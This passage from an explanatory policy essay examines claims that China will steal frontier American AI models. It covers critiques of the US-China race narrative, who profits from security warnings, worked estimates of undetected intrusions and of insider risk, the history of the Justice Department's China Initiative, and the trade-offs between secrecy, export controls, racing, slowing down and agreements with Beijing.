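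Other critics question the idea of an AI race between the US and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to an analysis quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race story is largely "a fiction" and the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. He and Heeks (2025) argue in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* that describing AI as a contest between two countries may misrepresent where AI capabilities are.

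### Who benefits from the warnings?

Brito and Watkins feared a "cyber-industrial complex" that would sell security to the government and stir up demand for it. CrowdStrike sells protection against the hackers it describes, and the FBI made its 50-to-1 comparison alongside a budget request. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it.

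AI companies benefit too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* warns that this makes them look too strategically important to fail.

AI companies that want lighter regulation gain by stressing China's ambitions, but they lose customers if people think China can easily steal from them. Their claims about China's plans therefore call for more caution than their admissions about their own security. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make a warning false, and critics who want slower development have their own motive to play down the Chinese threat.

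### Does secrecy hide many thefts or few?

The lack of public reports is weak evidence, and outsiders can't check what RAND's national security experts said about attacks that stayed secret.

Governments could make a better estimate without revealing individual cases. Suppose developers confidentially report 12 state intrusions that reached their research systems, while intelligence agencies independently know of 10. If four appear on both lists, the developers found 40 percent of the agencies' cases. If they also found 40 percent of all cases, the total is:

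12 ÷ 0.4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different intrusions out of an estimated total of about 30, so about 12 would be known only to the attackers. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations they can't count directly. If nine cases appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be only about 13, and if only one did, it would be 120.

The estimate would be too low if the best hackers avoided both kinds of detection, or if the agencies learned of most cases from the developers. Even a rough total would be more useful than another anonymous warning, but California's reporting rule is too narrow to provide that total.

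### Does capability show intent?

China's hackers can clearly attack AI companies, but that doesn't show how much effort Beijing would put into it. Even Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's leaders probably didn't yet appreciate how important AGI would be, and so weren't making their most extreme efforts. Meyers's 2030 date matches a 2017 Chinese government plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation. That is a goal of leading an industry, which is different from wanting global dominance, and neither goal amounts to an order to steal a model.

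The race critics' argument also doesn't rule out theft. A country that isn't racing to superintelligence may still steal a rival's work, because copying it can be cheaper than repeating it. The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies want American models' abilities, whatever their government plans.

Hendrycks and colleagues infer intent from the situation, since any state would fear a rival's superintelligence. They are predicting what states will do as models improve, which isn't evidence that China has already made a particular developer one of its top targets.

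Instructions to hackers would be much better evidence. A leak like i-Soon's that showed several state security bureaus paying for access to AI researchers would suggest broad demand. An order from Beijing that assigned a top team to one developer for years would suggest an OC5 operation. A leak that showed little interest in AI would be evidence that the threat is exaggerated, although one contractor's files would reveal only part of the system.

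### Could a thief use what it took?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become so complex that a country can't easily copy them from stolen designs. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and rarely write it down.

Jet engines are their best example. A slight impurity in a turbine blade or a small variation in a cooling hole can ruin an engine. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He said determination can't replace years of experience, though political scientists often told him that a determined state would find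 a way. China has since put its own engines in its J-20 fighter, which fits his view that imitation is slow but possible.

The argument is much weaker for model weights. Someone who steals an engine design still has to build the engine, but a copied model works exactly like the original if the thief has suitable computers and software. The argument is stronger for algorithmic insights, because a stolen training recipe may leave out failed experiments, odd settings and the judgement of the people who ran it. But Chinese developers already train models close to the frontier, so they have fewer gaps to fill than a newcomer would. They can also hire people who have the tacit knowledge.

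A developer could test this by giving a skilled outside team the training code and documents for one of its older models. It would forbid any contact with the original staff and measure how close the team came to the original model using the same amount of compute. If the team needed many extra months, leaked files would be less dangerous than they seem, and departing employees would deserve more attention.

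### Does attention to China distract from other attackers?

CrowdStrike's data suggest that criminals carry out roughly six times as many hands-on intrusions at technology companies as China-linked groups do. A developer doesn't have to divide its budget in that proportion, because most defences, such as limits on outgoing data, work regardless of the attacker's nationality.

The distraction is more serious when a company uses nationality or ancestry to decide whom to suspect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees of Chinese origin and 3,000 others. Suppose also that 0.2 percent of the first group and 0.1 percent of the second would steal for someone. The expected number of thieves is:

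- Chinese origin: 1,000 × 0.002 = 2
- Others: 3,000 × 0.001 = 3

Checking only employees of Chinese origin would miss three of the five thieves, even though this example assumes those employees are twice as likely as others to steal. It would also put 998 honest people under suspicion. Checking everyone with access to the weights makes more sense, because access determines what a thief can take.

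Developers could settle much of this by comparing their own records. They would need to know which attackers caused their serious incidents, which controls caught them, and how much each control cost.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can go wrong when a government looks for one country's spies. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but later charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants on official forms.

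In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases. Only about a quarter included charges under the economic espionage law, which also covers trade-secret theft. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the people and institutions charged. The conviction rate is partly misleading because some defendants were in China and never faced trial. But several prosecutions of academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022.

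The department ended the programme that February. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions but that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving is different from going. Still, researchers who moved to China would take with them the tacit knowledge that hackers struggle to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers in any American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals.

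The Initiative's cases also involved real spies, including Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation. But prosecutors didn't need the programme to pursue theft from an AI company, since they charged Linwei Ding in 2024, after it had ended. The number of cases doesn't measure China's share of all espionage, because the programme covered only cases connected to China.

### One threat, five policies

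People who agree that China can steal American AI still recommend opposite policies:

| Policy | How the threat supports it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter secrecy | A lead is worth little if a rival can copy it | Slows research, including safety research |
| Export controls on chips | A thief needs computers to use a stolen model widely | Small-scale use needs few chips |
| Faster development | The United States must stay ahead of a rival that copies | Produces better models to steal |
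| Slower development | New models can strengthen attackers before defences are ready | Rivals may not slow down |
| Agreements with Beijing | Neither side can rely on keeping a lead | Each side must be able to check on the other |

Aschenbrenner wants tighter secrecy, with government help. He argues that keeping 90 percent of the current research speed is better than letting China take everything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's doubts that private companies can stop state attackers as a reason for government involvement. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop those attackers would slow safety research substantially.

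Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long supported export controls. Rosen and Covino suggest strengthening them if intelligence shows that a rival is close to dangerous capabilities. According to War on the Rocks, supporters of light regulation also favour export controls, because they think chip limits and fast innovation would be enough to keep China from getting the best systems.

The argument for speed is common in Washington. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that "speed wins" in military AI, and Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should "outrace" China in innovation. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this arms-race framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

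Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute draws the opposite conclusion from GTG-1002's use of Claude. He told Fox Business that racing to deploy systems that help adversaries "appears fundamentally flawed". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI*. With Rendall, they warn that the United States could lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether. They want Washington to improve AI safety alone and with other countries.

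The case for speed is weakest if theft is easy. Suppose a developer has a seven-month lead and a 50 percent chance of losing all of it to theft. Racing might extend the lead to ten months, while better security might halve the chance of theft:

- Racing: 10 months × 0.5 = 5 months
- Better security: 7 months × 0.75 = 5.25 months

On these assumptions, security preserves slightly more of the lead than racing does, without making the race more dangerous. If theft were unlikely, racing would preserve more of the lead, but supporters of racing could no longer use theft as a reason to hurry.

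If security can't lower the risk much, agreements become more attractive, because neither country can expect to stay ahead. But theft makes agreements harder to keep, since a state could stop training its own models and steal someone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a rival's project without revealing its secrets, but admit that such inspections are still speculative. In June 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington said the two countries' leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Claims Journal. Both governments could take part while continuing to spy on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout their arms-control talks.
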